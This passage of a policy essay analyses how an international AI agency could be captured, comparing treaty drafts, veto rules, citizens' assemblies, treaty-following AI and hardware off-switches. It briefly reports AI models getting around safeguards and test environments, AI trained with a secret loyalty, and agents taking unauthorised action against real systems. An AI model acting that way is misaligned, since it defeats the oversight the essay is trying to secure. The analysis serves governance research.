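A council of governments may be too slow to respond when researchers find a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. If waiting would pose a security risk, the draft therefore lets the Director-General immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council votes if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. The drafters acknowledge that governments may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, but they think experts may be just as wary of letting diplomats settle technical questions.

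No article expressly forbids the Director-General from reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day. A lawyer could object that reissuing a change keeps the old one in effect, which requires the Council's approval. But the Director-General could alter the figure slightly each month and call it a new change. Unless enough Council members voted to stop this, the Director-General could extend a temporary power indefinitely.

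A single 30-day period could also be enough to do lasting harm, because the draft does not limit the Director-General to tightening the rules. It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The drafters estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to perform that many. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. In 30 days it could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 260 times the limit. A captured Director-General could raise the limit for a month, on the pretext of an urgent defensive project, and let a friendly developer finish a very large training run before the Council had to vote. The Council could then restore the old limit, but the developer would already have the model.

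This loophole is easy to close. The treaty could let the Director-General tighten limits alone but require the Council's consent to loosen them. It could also bar a second emergency change on the same subject until the Council had voted on the first. A captor could still tighten limits against a rival, but only for 30 days. The rules would also constrain honest officials, because if six members boycotted the Council, a justified emergency limit would lapse after 30 days and the Director-General could not renew it.

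### Licensing friends and outlawing rivals

Under Article II of the draft, the ISIA must assume that a developer is trying to create superintelligence if the developer breaks the training limits without the agency's explicit authorisation. This assumption does not apply to a university that trains a small model without seeking authorisation, because the model is within the limits.

This clause makes sense because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a developer who wanted superintelligence could claim to be working on medicine. The agency therefore judges projects by the computing power they use, which it can measure.

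A captured agency would control both conditions. Suppose that someone captures the Director-General and ten members of the Council. Those ten can exempt a friendly company from the limits if the Director-General considers its project safe. The Director-General can meanwhile lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. A rival halfway through a run of 5 × 10²³ operations, which was allowed when it began, is now over the limit, and no article protects runs already under way. If the agency also withdraws the rival's authorisation, it must presume that the rival is building superintelligence. Other states could then cite the presumption to justify Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures ranging from sabotage to military strikes.

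A captor with fewer votes would have other options. Exempting one project takes two-thirds of the Council, but an ordinary majority of eight can raise the limit for everyone, and could do so just when an ally was ready to benefit. A captor could also delay projects without any votes. Developers must report runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and a run counts as approved if the ISIA has not replied after 30 days, but the agency may extend that period as often as it likes. It can also pause a run that shows worrying signs until it considers the run safe, with no deadline.

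A developer's government could appeal against long delays, but only to the Director-General or the Council. The Council also judges disputes between members and reviews the use of Protective Actions, but no article requires a member to step aside when the Council considers that member's case. A fairer version of the presumption would let the accused present evidence to someone who had not set the limit, and apply only limits that were in force when the run began.

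### Who can change the rules

The amendment rule makes it very difficult for a captor to rewrite the treaty. A third of the member states must agree to consider an amendment, and any single state can then defeat it by objecting. If the Council has recommended the amendment, it takes effect after 90 days unless a state rejects it, so states that say nothing do not block it. The drafters want to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it.

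The same rule would protect a captor who had already found a weakness in the treaty. If a Director-General began reissuing emergency changes every month, one friendly state could block an amendment forbidding it. The other members could still recall the Director-General, but only with the support of two-thirds of the Council.

A bloc might also be able to get around the amendment rule. The draft leaves the details of how regions share the ten elected seats to an annex, which the Conference can revise on the Council's recommendation. Changes to voting procedures require a full amendment, but it is unclear whether the distribution of seats counts as a voting procedure. The draft also does not specify what majority the Conference needs to revise the annex. A bloc that controlled the Council for a year could try to use the annex to give its own region more seats, and so keep control.

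### The price of a veto

The ISIA's great powers might never accept a council that could outvote them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. His plan drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal report but added a demand that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over punishing violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. He refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out.

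Baruch reasonably wanted to prevent a violator from protecting itself with a veto, but the ten-to-nothing vote shows why the Soviet Union objected. The United States could usually find a majority in the UN of 1946, so for Moscow, majority rule meant that a hostile bloc would decide who had broken the rules. Some American critics thought the veto was not worth a fight, since a great power caught building bombs was unlikely to submit to a vote anyway.

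China could make a similar calculation about the ISIA, because the United States, Britain and France hold three of its permanent seats and would need only five of the ten elected members for a majority. The United States might fear that all the other members would form a coalition against it. The drafters concede that states may not trust the agency to stay independent of its most powerful members.

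Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) chose the opposite arrangement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their preprint, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, shares much of its text with the ISIA draft, but the Executive Council it proposes begins with only two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to any positive decision, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that does the agency's daily work. They can invite other states to join their discussions and may later admit some as members.

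Neither the United States nor China could turn this council against the other, so both might accept it. How much harm a deadlock does depends on what it blocks. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations can begin, inspectors from both countries must approve it in writing at the site. If they disagree, the run doesn't start, so the deadlock is safe. A challenge inspection also needs the approval of both members of the Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Either could also veto an order to pause a run that had begun to look dangerous.

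Possible designs differ widely in their rules for opening an inspection. The table applies the chemical treaty's rule to a council of 15.

| Rule | Needed to start an inspection | Needed to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| ISIA draft, reading Article X as a majority of all members | 8 of 15 | 8 by voting no, or 6 by staying away |
| US–China council of Scher and colleagues | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, applied to 15 members | 1 | 12 |

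Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by having each country use its own intelligence services to check compliance. But their proposal gives much less protection to countries other than the United States and China. If those two agreed to exempt their own companies, no other government could vote against it.

MSADS, the 2026 proposal for redundant enforcement, takes the European Coal and Steel Community as its model. In 1951 six countries put two industries essential for war under a High Authority of nine people. The members could not take instructions from governments, and no more than two could come from the same country. They decided by majority, so a single government had no veto over most of their work. The treaty balanced this independence by giving other bodies power to check the Authority. National ministers had to consent to some of its strongest measures, a two-thirds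 vote of a parliamentary assembly could force all nine members to resign, and states and companies could ask a court to annul its decisions.

These limits worked, but they sometimes blocked action the Authority wanted to take. When unsold coal piled up in the late 1950s, the Authority asked the ministers to declare a "manifest crisis" so that it could impose production quotas, and in May 1959 they refused. An AI agency with the same rule could identify a real emergency and still fail to get permission to act. The Authority was also an easier case, since its six founding states were neighbours on the same side of the Cold War, while an AI treaty would have to bind the United States and China.

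The ISIA treaty sets short deadlines to avoid a choice between speed and consent. A state accused of breaking the treaty must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. This is meant to be fast enough that other states will wait for a ruling before they act alone. But the deadlines only help if the Council can then reach a decision, and members who want to protect a violator have strong reason to block one.

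### Courts and auditors

The ISIA's Council sets the rules, enforces them and judges complaints, so the most obvious addition is a court. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the ISIA draft has no provision for taking disputes to a court. A judge could annul a fifth consecutive emergency order, or decide whether an inspection needs six votes or eight.

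Some courts can act much faster than the tribunal that heard Bustani's case. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The next day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. In 2001 the Court ruled that its order had been binding. A court for the AI regime could probably be fast enough if judges were always on call, but its orders would help only if somebody other than the captured agency could carry them out. The court would also need protection against blocked appointments like those that disabled the WTO's Appellate Body.

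Outside auditors could look for problems that nobody had yet taken to court. They could compare the chip registry with what is actually in the data centres, or check whether the agency extends its reviews more often for one country's companies than for another's. Such patterns might show that the agency had been captured even if each decision seemed reasonable. But audits help only if the findings reach people who can act on them. UN auditors wrote dozens of reports on the Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, and member states generally did not see them until an independent inquiry published them in 2005. An AI treaty could require auditors to report directly to every member state, although states would then worry about their secrets being exposed.

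Who hires the auditors also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit outside evaluators, but *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that a rival government has little reason to believe the results if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risks to look for. An auditor whom the Director-General appoints would have the same problem.

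### A citizens' assembly

Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. She compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only if he expects the others to leave. If states are in this position, they need evidence from a source they all trust that the others are slowing down too, but they don't need a world power to force them.

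This argument supports an agency weaker than the ISIA and so less worth capturing. The argument fails if some government prefers to win the race, since better information will not persuade that government to wait. An assembly could still be a useful check on a strong agency. If organisers draw its members by lot, a captor cannot know in advance whom to bribe, and members who serve only once have no career to protect.

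Time is the most serious difficulty. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a global assembly held after deliberations in as many countries as possible, but warns that there may not be enough time for it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could meet before any crisis to decide what officials may do in an emergency, and again afterwards to judge whether they stayed within those limits. This would suit the Director-General's 30-day powers well. The assembly could decide in advance how often the Director-General may use them and for what, so nobody would have to consult it during a dangerous training run.

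A small assembly may also fail to represent the world. Such bodies have historically had tens or hundreds of members (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In a random sample of 100 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 would not show which side most people in the world would take. The Carnegie Endowment suggests using AI to sort comments from far more people, but somebody would have to check the AI's summaries.

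Someone who wanted to capture the institution but could not choose its members would probably try to influence what they learn. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an American council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Companies would have to train their models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. The members would first spend three months learning about AI from material compiled by experts in government and industry. They would need some such preparation because most citizens know little about AI, but it would give the experts considerable influence over the result. In an international assembly, governments would fight over who compiled this material.

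*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that plans for a global assembly were under way in March 2025, though its first subject was to be climate change. No treaty would oblige an AI agency to obey such a body. If one did, the body would hold real power over AI, and states would have a stronger reason to interfere with the assembly.

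### AI that refuses to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, offers a possible substitute for officials who would refuse an improper order. States would deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless they would violate a particular treaty. If the agents worked and other states could verify how they were built, a government could show that its AI would comply with the treaty without letting inspectors watch everything the AI did.

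The article concerns agents that states deploy, but an international agency could apply the same idea to its own AI systems. A captured Director-General might order the AI that sorts the ISIA's monitoring data to delete evidence of a friendly state's forbidden training run. A treaty-following system would refuse, and would report the order to every member if its designers had built it to do so.

The article presents the scheme as conditional on solving several technical and legal problems, including reliability. Landemore and Tang observe that AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments, which is a reason to doubt their reliability as guards. Whoever trains the system could also give it a secret loyalty.

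A reliable system would still have to interpret the treaty. The article suggests using the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or writing special rules and creating a tribunal for hard cases. But many of the abuses possible under the ISIA draft would be lawful on a literal reading. If the Director-General lowered a limit to catch a rival, a system that read the treaty literally would enforce the new limit. If its designers told it to follow the treaty's purpose as well as its words, it might refuse the order. But it would then be judging for itself when the Director-General was acting in bad faith, and member states might reasonably wonder who would overrule it if it was wrong.

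The system would also be only as secure as the computers that run it. A Director-General who controlled those computers could replace the system with a model that obeyed the Director-General.

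## Giving the power to halt AI to both an institution and its member states

Courts, voting rules and treaty-following AI would all operate inside the agency, so someone who took control of it could disable them one after another. MSADS assumes that the agency may be captured despite these safeguards, so it lets member states halt AI projects without the agency. It combines the older idea of putting all advanced AI under a single institution with that of having no institution and letting states stop one another.

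### One institution or none

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one institution a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) MAGIC's researchers would work in a highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power everywhere else. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same as in the later ISIA draft.

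Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, argue that a worldwide cap on computing power would let MAGIC work without being drawn into a race. Member states would enforce the cap by ordering cloud-computing companies to refuse jobs that exceed it. They would also withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. MAGIC would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving these safe.

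Several other proposals include a similar central laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews two, one for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10²³ operations and one for an international lab for models above a "tolerable" level of risk. The Global Governance Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* summarises another, which would rest on the UN, an engineers' association and a coalition of governments and companies.

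The danger of sole access to advanced AI applies fully to MAGIC, because its own work has to be exempt from the ban that member states enforce on everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government if AI then improves fast enough. It also lists milder outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up, but catching up would be illegal under a monopoly.

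Hausenloy and colleagues discuss some drawbacks of centralisation. They think it could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium and what laws would enforce it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the purest version of leaving the power to halt AI with states, which threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It has no central institution to capture. But each state has to decide from its own intelligence what counts as a bid for dominance, and states too weak to carry out sabotage have no say. Two governments may also interpret the same satellite picture differently, and there is no institution to settle the disagreement.

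MAIM also would not stop much of the AI race. MSADS points out that even if the threat of sabotage kept every country's AI equally capable, countries would still race to hand their factories, ministries and armies over to it. A government that insisted on human approval for important decisions would fall behind one that didn't, and being able to stop each other's data centres through sabotage would not give states a reason to slow down together.

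### Why a single body is brittle

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared centralised and fragmented governance before either proposal was published. It examined the record of international regimes for trade, climate and other subjects, and found good arguments on both sides.

A central body has more influence over states and can stop agreements from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, so for years one environmental treaty undermined the aims of another. Taking part in a central body also costs less, which matters to countries that cannot afford to send experts to dozens of meetings.

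Central bodies take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Once established, central bodies can be vulnerable to capture or unable to adapt when circumstances change, which Cihon and colleagues call being brittle. Lobbyists need to influence only one institution, and the power that makes it useful also makes its capture more harmful. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as an example of capture. A regime spread across several institutions would fail to the same degree only if they all failed at once.

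The WTO illustrates both the strength and the brittleness of centralisation. It was the paper's best example of a strong central body, since negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. But by the time the paper appeared in February 2020, the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear appeals for two months.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that whether scattered institutions are safer than a central one depends on the design. Powerful states have the resources to send representatives to every forum, so they may be able to capture many small bodies as well as one large one. But adopting a bad central structure that nobody can later change may be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and clauses that make powers expire.

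The argument that many bodies rarely fail at the same time resembles the argument for redundant enforcement, but in a scattered regime each body usually has its own subject. If the body responsible for AI weapons stops working, the body responsible for self-driving cars doesn't take over its duties. Redundant enforcement needs at least two parties that can do the same job, which is more expensive and gives them more chances to quarrel.

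### How MSADS divides the power

MSADS is a 16-page summary of a longer, unfinished report. Its author posted it online in 2026 and asked readers for criticism. No government has adopted the plan, which omits many details that would matter in a treaty.

The author warns that watching large training runs may not be enough, and estimates that the same chips become about nine times more useful each year. Better training methods account for a factor of about three, and improvements after training, such as better ways of using a finished model, add roughly another factor of three. The first factor fits estimates Ho and colleagues cite of the falling cost of training, while the second is harder to measure. Developers can also spread work over several sites and get more from a finished model by running many copies of it.

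For this reason, MSADS would bring most frontier compute under central control, including chips that run finished models. The central institution, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), would track chips from the factory to a small number of approved facilities. It would start with existing large data centres and gradually merge them. AI research above a certain compute threshold would require its supervision, and the threshold would fall as methods improved.

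The IOCCR would develop AI it considered safe, and member states would use it on the IOCCR's computers for approved purposes. The IOCCR would monitor everything these systems exchanged with the outside world and share the technologies the systems invented. As trust grew, states would regain control of more of the computers, under quotas that took account of population and need. The IOCCR would then become mainly a monitoring body.

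Because the IOCCR would have a monopoly on advanced AI models, it could punish a state without touching the state's property. For a minor violation, it would cut off the state's access to the best models, and for a more serious one, to all advanced models. In the gravest cases, it would also reduce the state's access to general computing power. Each step would need the consent of a larger share of the members than the one before.

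Member states would have their own means of enforcement. They would monitor AI development independently, and designated national authorities would oversee the IOCCR itself. If enough member states agreed, they could use off-switches to shut down computers remotely without the IOCCR's approval. The suggested threshold is about 30% of members, though it could be higher, possibly above 50%. Members could also vote for a general pause in AI progress against the IOCCR's wishes. As a last resort, a state with the military means could attack a data centre alone. MSADS would put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

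The institution needs broad agreement to impose its harshest measures, which protects members from a hostile majority. But a minority of states is enough to trigger the states' off-switches, which makes it hard for a coalition to shield a dangerous project.

An unwarranted shutdown under MSADS could be more disruptive than one ordered by a body that only inspects. If governments, hospitals and banks in dozens of countries ran AI on the IOCCR's computers, switching off a facility would interrupt all of them. The off-switches would need to stop training without stopping everything else, or members might hesitate to use them when a danger was real.

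The order in which the chips and off-switches are put in place also matters. The IOCCR would start with a strong executive so that it could concentrate compute quickly. This executive would be modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, with the same kinds of checks by ministers and a parliament from the start. But the IOCCR would also set up the system meant to let states restrain it, so someone who captured it early could collect the chips and keep postponing the off-switches. A treaty could prevent this by forbidding the IOCCR to accept chips until the members had tested their own means of shutting them down.

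### Thirty per cent of how many members?

The author says that the 30% threshold is high enough to prevent a handful of states from abusing the off-switches. Whether it is depends on how many states are members. MSADS could begin with Europe's largest economies, or with only Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and admit others later.

| Members | Needed to halt at 30% | Needed to prevent a halt at 30% | Needed to halt by simple majority | Needed to prevent a halt by simple majority |
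|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 30 | 71 | 51 | 50 |

With three members, any one of them could shut down the computers of the other two. With 100 members, a captor who wanted to protect a project would have to keep 71 governments from voting to stop it. This is a much stronger defence against failing to halt a project that should be halted than the ISIA's council offers, since six members could prevent the council from meeting by staying away.

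The rule also gives every government an equal vote. Among 100 members, the 30 smallest could shut down computers that most of the world's people relied on. The United States and China would probably demand extra votes, but if votes reflected economic size, those two might reach 30% by themselves. One compromise would be a low threshold for a halt of a few days and a higher one for extending it. States could then stop a suspicious project quickly without letting a minority close it permanently.

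### When a member state cheats

Suppose first that the IOCCR is honest and a member state secretly builds a large AI system. The IOCCR should notice if the chips that left a factory don't match those that arrived at approved sites. Other states might learn of the project from satellites, spies or engineers who have worked on it.

The IOCCR would ask to inspect the site and, if the state refused, begin to withdraw that state's access to models. This would hurt a state whose economy relied on them, but would do little to one that had already built its own and kept the chips on its territory. The other members would then try the off-switches on the chips. If these failed, a state with the means could use sabotage or, in an extreme case, force.

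Having two enforcers helps in this case because a minority of states could still use the off-switches if the violator's allies blocked the broad majority needed to cut off its computing power. The remaining danger comes mainly from chips that nobody counted. A country that makes its own chips can leave out the off-switches, and the author expects China to become less dependent on foreign chips in the coming years.

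A hidden stock of AI chips can also become more dangerous without growing. Suppose a state hides 1% of the world's AI chips and learns of improved methods as quickly as everyone else. If methods improve about ninefold a year, as the author estimates, then in a little over two years those chips could do as much as all the world's AI chips can do now. The IOCCR would still have far more computing power and the same improved methods, and it could use this advantage to prepare defences. But if AI of a certain level is dangerous even when others have it too, the IOCCR's advantage wouldn't remove the danger.

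States may also fail to detect the project. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a weapons programme of about 40,000 people. Western intelligence estimated the programme at about a tenth of its true size until defectors revealed more. An AI project might need far fewer people.

### When the captor is inside the institution

Now suppose the states are honest but a director and some senior staff have taken over the IOCCR. They use its computers to train a system that obeys only them, and record the work as safety research.

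Foreign intelligence services would find this much harder to detect than a secret data centre. The IOCCR is supposed to run the largest training projects in the world, so the electricity use, heat and chip deliveries would all look normal. The captors could also alter the IOCCR's logs of what its AI systems did. Only people or instruments inside the facility that reported directly to national governments would have a good chance of detecting anything wrong. But the inspections in Iraq showed that governments may use such access to spy.

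Under MSADS, if a whistle-blower or a national observer raised the alarm, 30% of the members could shut the facility down. This would be quicker than under MAGIC's monopoly, where the members would have to recover control of the institution or take its site by force. The off-switches would work only if they didn't depend on systems that the captors control.

The captors could discourage members from voting for a halt. They would control how computing power was allocated, so they could offer a bigger share to a government that was considering a halt. They could also warn that a shutdown would cut off the AI services its citizens relied on. Among 100 members, they would need to keep 71 from voting for a halt, but many of those might prefer to wait for better evidence anyway.

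MSADS offers less protection if the captors withhold AI than if they build it. They could falsely accuse a state of a violation and deny it access to advanced models. Other states could switch off the IOCCR's computers in protest, but this would not restore the victim's access. The power to halt AI lets members act when the IOCCR fails to stop something it should. To deal with a wrongful stop, they would need another power as well, such as a vote that obliged the data centre's operators to restore access, or national reserves of computing power large enough for essential services. But such reserves would also weaken the IOCCR's threats against states that really had broken the rules.

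### When a great power helps the captor

The hardest case is an alliance between the captors and a great power. Suppose the IOCCR's main facilities are in a nuclear-armed state whose government secretly agrees to share in the captors' project.

The other members' intelligence services might report a forbidden project while the IOCCR and its great-power ally denied it and produced records to support the denial. A small state without satellites or AI experts would have to decide whom to believe. It might also depend on the great power for trade or military protection.

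The collective off-switch is still valuable here, because the great power cannot veto its use the way Russia vetoed the Syrian inquiry. But the great power might try to disable the switches. It controls the roads and power lines around the facilities, and its engineers could work on the chips without interference. It would have a strong incentive to act before anyone called a vote.

If the switches failed, the other states would have to choose between accepting the project and attacking a nuclear-armed state's territory. The author thinks they would still have time, because a nuclear deterrent is easier to preserve than to destroy, and even the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. This is a guess about technology that doesn't exist, and if the period were shorter, the plan would have little to fall back on.

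The claim that the regime would remain robust "even if any single actor" falls may be roughly right, but two fall in this scenario. The great power would protect the captors even though it is one of the states meant to restrain them. The other members would keep their votes, but perhaps only two or three could back those votes with force.

### Would it protect people from their own governments?

The author claims that MSADS would also prevent power from concentrating within states. Modern governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives those citizens some influence. If machines did the work, a government could ignore the public, as rulers who live off oil revenue sometimes do. The author thinks competition would push even democracies in this direction, because a state that kept people in charge of important decisions would be slower than its rivals. By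 ending this competition, MSADS would let states keep their democratic procedures without falling behind.

This is plausible for a democracy that wants to remain democratic. A parliament could take a year to debate whether AI should run the police without worrying that a rival would use that year to gain a military advantage. MSADS would also make some AI-assisted coups harder. A president who could not train a large model outside the IOCCR would struggle to build one secretly loyal to himself, and the IOCCR might notice if he used an approved model to plan a takeover.

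But competition is only one reason a government might stop needing its citizens. AI could replace workers in a peaceful world too, and under MSADS the IOCCR would distribute computing power and AI-made technology to governments. A ruler who received these benefits would depend less on his citizens, much like a ruler with oil revenue. The plan does not require him to share the benefits with the population, and ending the race would not make him want to.

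Much would depend on which uses are approved. If governments could use the IOCCR's models for domestic surveillance, MSADS might make repression easier. If the IOCCR could forbid this, an international body would be deciding how each country polices itself, which many governments would refuse to accept. Governments could also describe surveillance of the opposition as crime prevention, as some describe their critics to Interpol as criminals.

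MSADS would protect better against abuse by the institution than against abuse by member governments within their own countries, because those governments would also hold the off-switches. A persecuted minority or an opposition party would have no vote, and 30% of member governments might well sympathise with the persecutor. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project, but notes that it would be more centralised than regulated private companies, which could lead to concentration and abuse of power.

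The plan may therefore reduce one important pressure towards dictatorship, but only while the regime works and states remain in it. Protecting citizens would take further conditions, such as requiring a national parliament or court to approve each use of AI by the police, and letting outsiders verify that this happens.

### Getting states to join

The United States would give up a large advantage by handing its computers to the IOCCR, so much of the plan is about persuading it to do so. European states would prepare a detailed treaty and form a coalition that others could join, possibly with Canada, Japan and South Korea. They would try to build international agreement that developing AI past certain points outside a common project threatens everybody. France and Britain would make their nuclear forces harder to destroy. Finally, they would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms,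 what kind of AI development might lead them to intervene.

The author draws here on the essay *Coercive Cooperation*, which proposes using strategic pressure to overcome barriers to mutual benefit, without extracting concessions. In the author's view, a French announcement of this kind would be a warning and not a threat, because France would be responding to a danger to itself while offering cooperation. The government receiving it might not appreciate the distinction. If it joined because it feared attack, it would also have good reason to hide some chips.

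The vagueness is useful for deterrence because France is not committed to attack at a fixed point, and a rival does not know exactly how far it can go. But vagueness would be a poor basis for the regime's rules, because a member voting on whether to shut down a facility needs to know what they forbid, and an accused state needs to be able to show that it obeyed them.

The author expects that France would start applying this pressure only once AI systems did a substantial share of AI research. French engineers at the leading companies would probably know when that had happened, but the political debate would then have to move very quickly. The author admits that trying to sway public opinion in other countries could backfire, and ends the appendix unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

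It is also unclear whether states could build the regime in time. As evidence that governments can act quickly, the author cites the Coal and Steel Community, which took about 27 months to go from the French foreign minister's proposal in May 1950 to its first working institutions. The Kyoto Protocol took 11 years. The Community was also easier to create than MSADS would be, since MSADS would need the United States and China to give up control of their most important technology. The author expects states to see the need for such a regime, but perhaps only after the dangers of the alternatives have become painfully obvious.

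If states refuse, the author's second choice is a project led by the United States and other democracies that would pause when AI begins to automate AI research. This would give its members more time to study safety, but outsiders would have no off-switch for the project and would again have to rely on the threats of MAIM.

### How many states could use the power

Few states can act as independent enforcers, because a state must be able to find out what an AI project is doing, judge whether the project is dangerous, and stop it if necessary.

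The best recent evidence on the ability to judge is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). It covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Britain, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. None of the 20 hosts a company that trains the most advanced models. The paper reviews laws and official guidance in force or under discussion by 30 July 2026 for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

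Sixteen of the 20 governments address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI have the power to act on what they find. Most prohibitions cover what people do with AI rather than what a system can do, so a regulator usually has to wait until somebody misuses a system before it can intervene.

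Schwab and colleagues mention that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 incidents, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Under MSADS, a finding like this could lead the British government to vote for a halt, even though the institute itself has no powers. The government would need a procedure for turning a technical report into a vote within hours or days, and someone with the authority to cast it.

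The survey doesn't show how many states could stop a project abroad, because it excludes defence and national security, and so leaves out governments' cyber units, spies and missiles. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and long-range forces, however limited their AI regulators may be. Peru and Kenya have neither, so the collective off-switch would be their only real way to stop a foreign data centre. Stronger domestic laws would help them only a little, since the AI companies they worry about are mostly abroad.

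Under MSADS, many states could vote but few could act alone. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a world in which 100 governments could each destroy a data centre would be extremely dangerous. But it means the claim that every member can enforce the rules independently applies mainly to voting. The few states able to use force would overlap heavily with the likely captors of the governing body.

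Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic way to involve more states. Under their treaty, an international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development above a certain amount of computing power. The treaty would not concentrate the world's chips in one organisation, so there would be less to seize. Schwab and colleagues' findings suggest that most of the countries in the survey would first have to give their evaluators new powers. These countries could start before any treaty exists, for instance by letting evaluators refuse domestic approval for a model.

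Until they do, small states would probably rely on larger allies to tell them when a project was dangerous. In a regime of 100 members, 30 governments might then vote for a halt based on a single American or Chinese intelligence report. If that report was wrong or deliberately misleading, the 30 votes would offer little more protection against an unjustified halt than one vote would.

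## Off-switches and who holds the keys

If thirty governments voted to halt a training run but the company's own government told it to continue, the vote would have no effect unless those governments could shut down the chips remotely. MSADS relies on off-switches for this, and AI 2040 Plan A, a scenario from July 2026, would give the United States and China a switch over each other's new data centres. Both are only proposals. A government or official able to operate such a switch alone could control the regime without winning a vote, so designers have to decide who holds the keys as well as how the hardware works.

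### Chips that need a permit to run

In one design, a chip's permission to work runs out. The chip would leave the factory with a small protected circuit containing a meter and a public key, a number that can check a digital signature but can't be used to forge one. The meter counts down as the chip works. Before it reaches zero, the data centre asks the keyholders for a new permit. They sign a message that identifies the chip, sets how much more work it may do, and includes a fresh random number so that the permit can't be reused. The chip checks the signature and resets its meter. If the meter reaches zero before a valid permit arrives, the chip stops working.

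The keyholders can therefore stop the chips by not renewing their permits, but the chips can keep running until their current permits run out. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could pass the ISIA draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, so a weekly permit would let it do about 60 times that much. To stop it at the limit, each permit would have to cover only about 10¹⁹ operations per chip and be renewed every two or three hours. With permits that short, a broken cable could shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the chips. A regime would want long permits for ordinary services and short ones for large training runs, which requires hardware that can distinguish the two.

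Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are an attempt to provide this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann et al., 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to AI hardware, in an enclosure that protects it from tampering. The processor would check the chip's activity against a set of rules, which might cap the computation in a training run or control how a finished model is deployed. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. Authorised parties could update the rules later. In principle, the hardware could block a forbidden training run while other work on the same chips continued.

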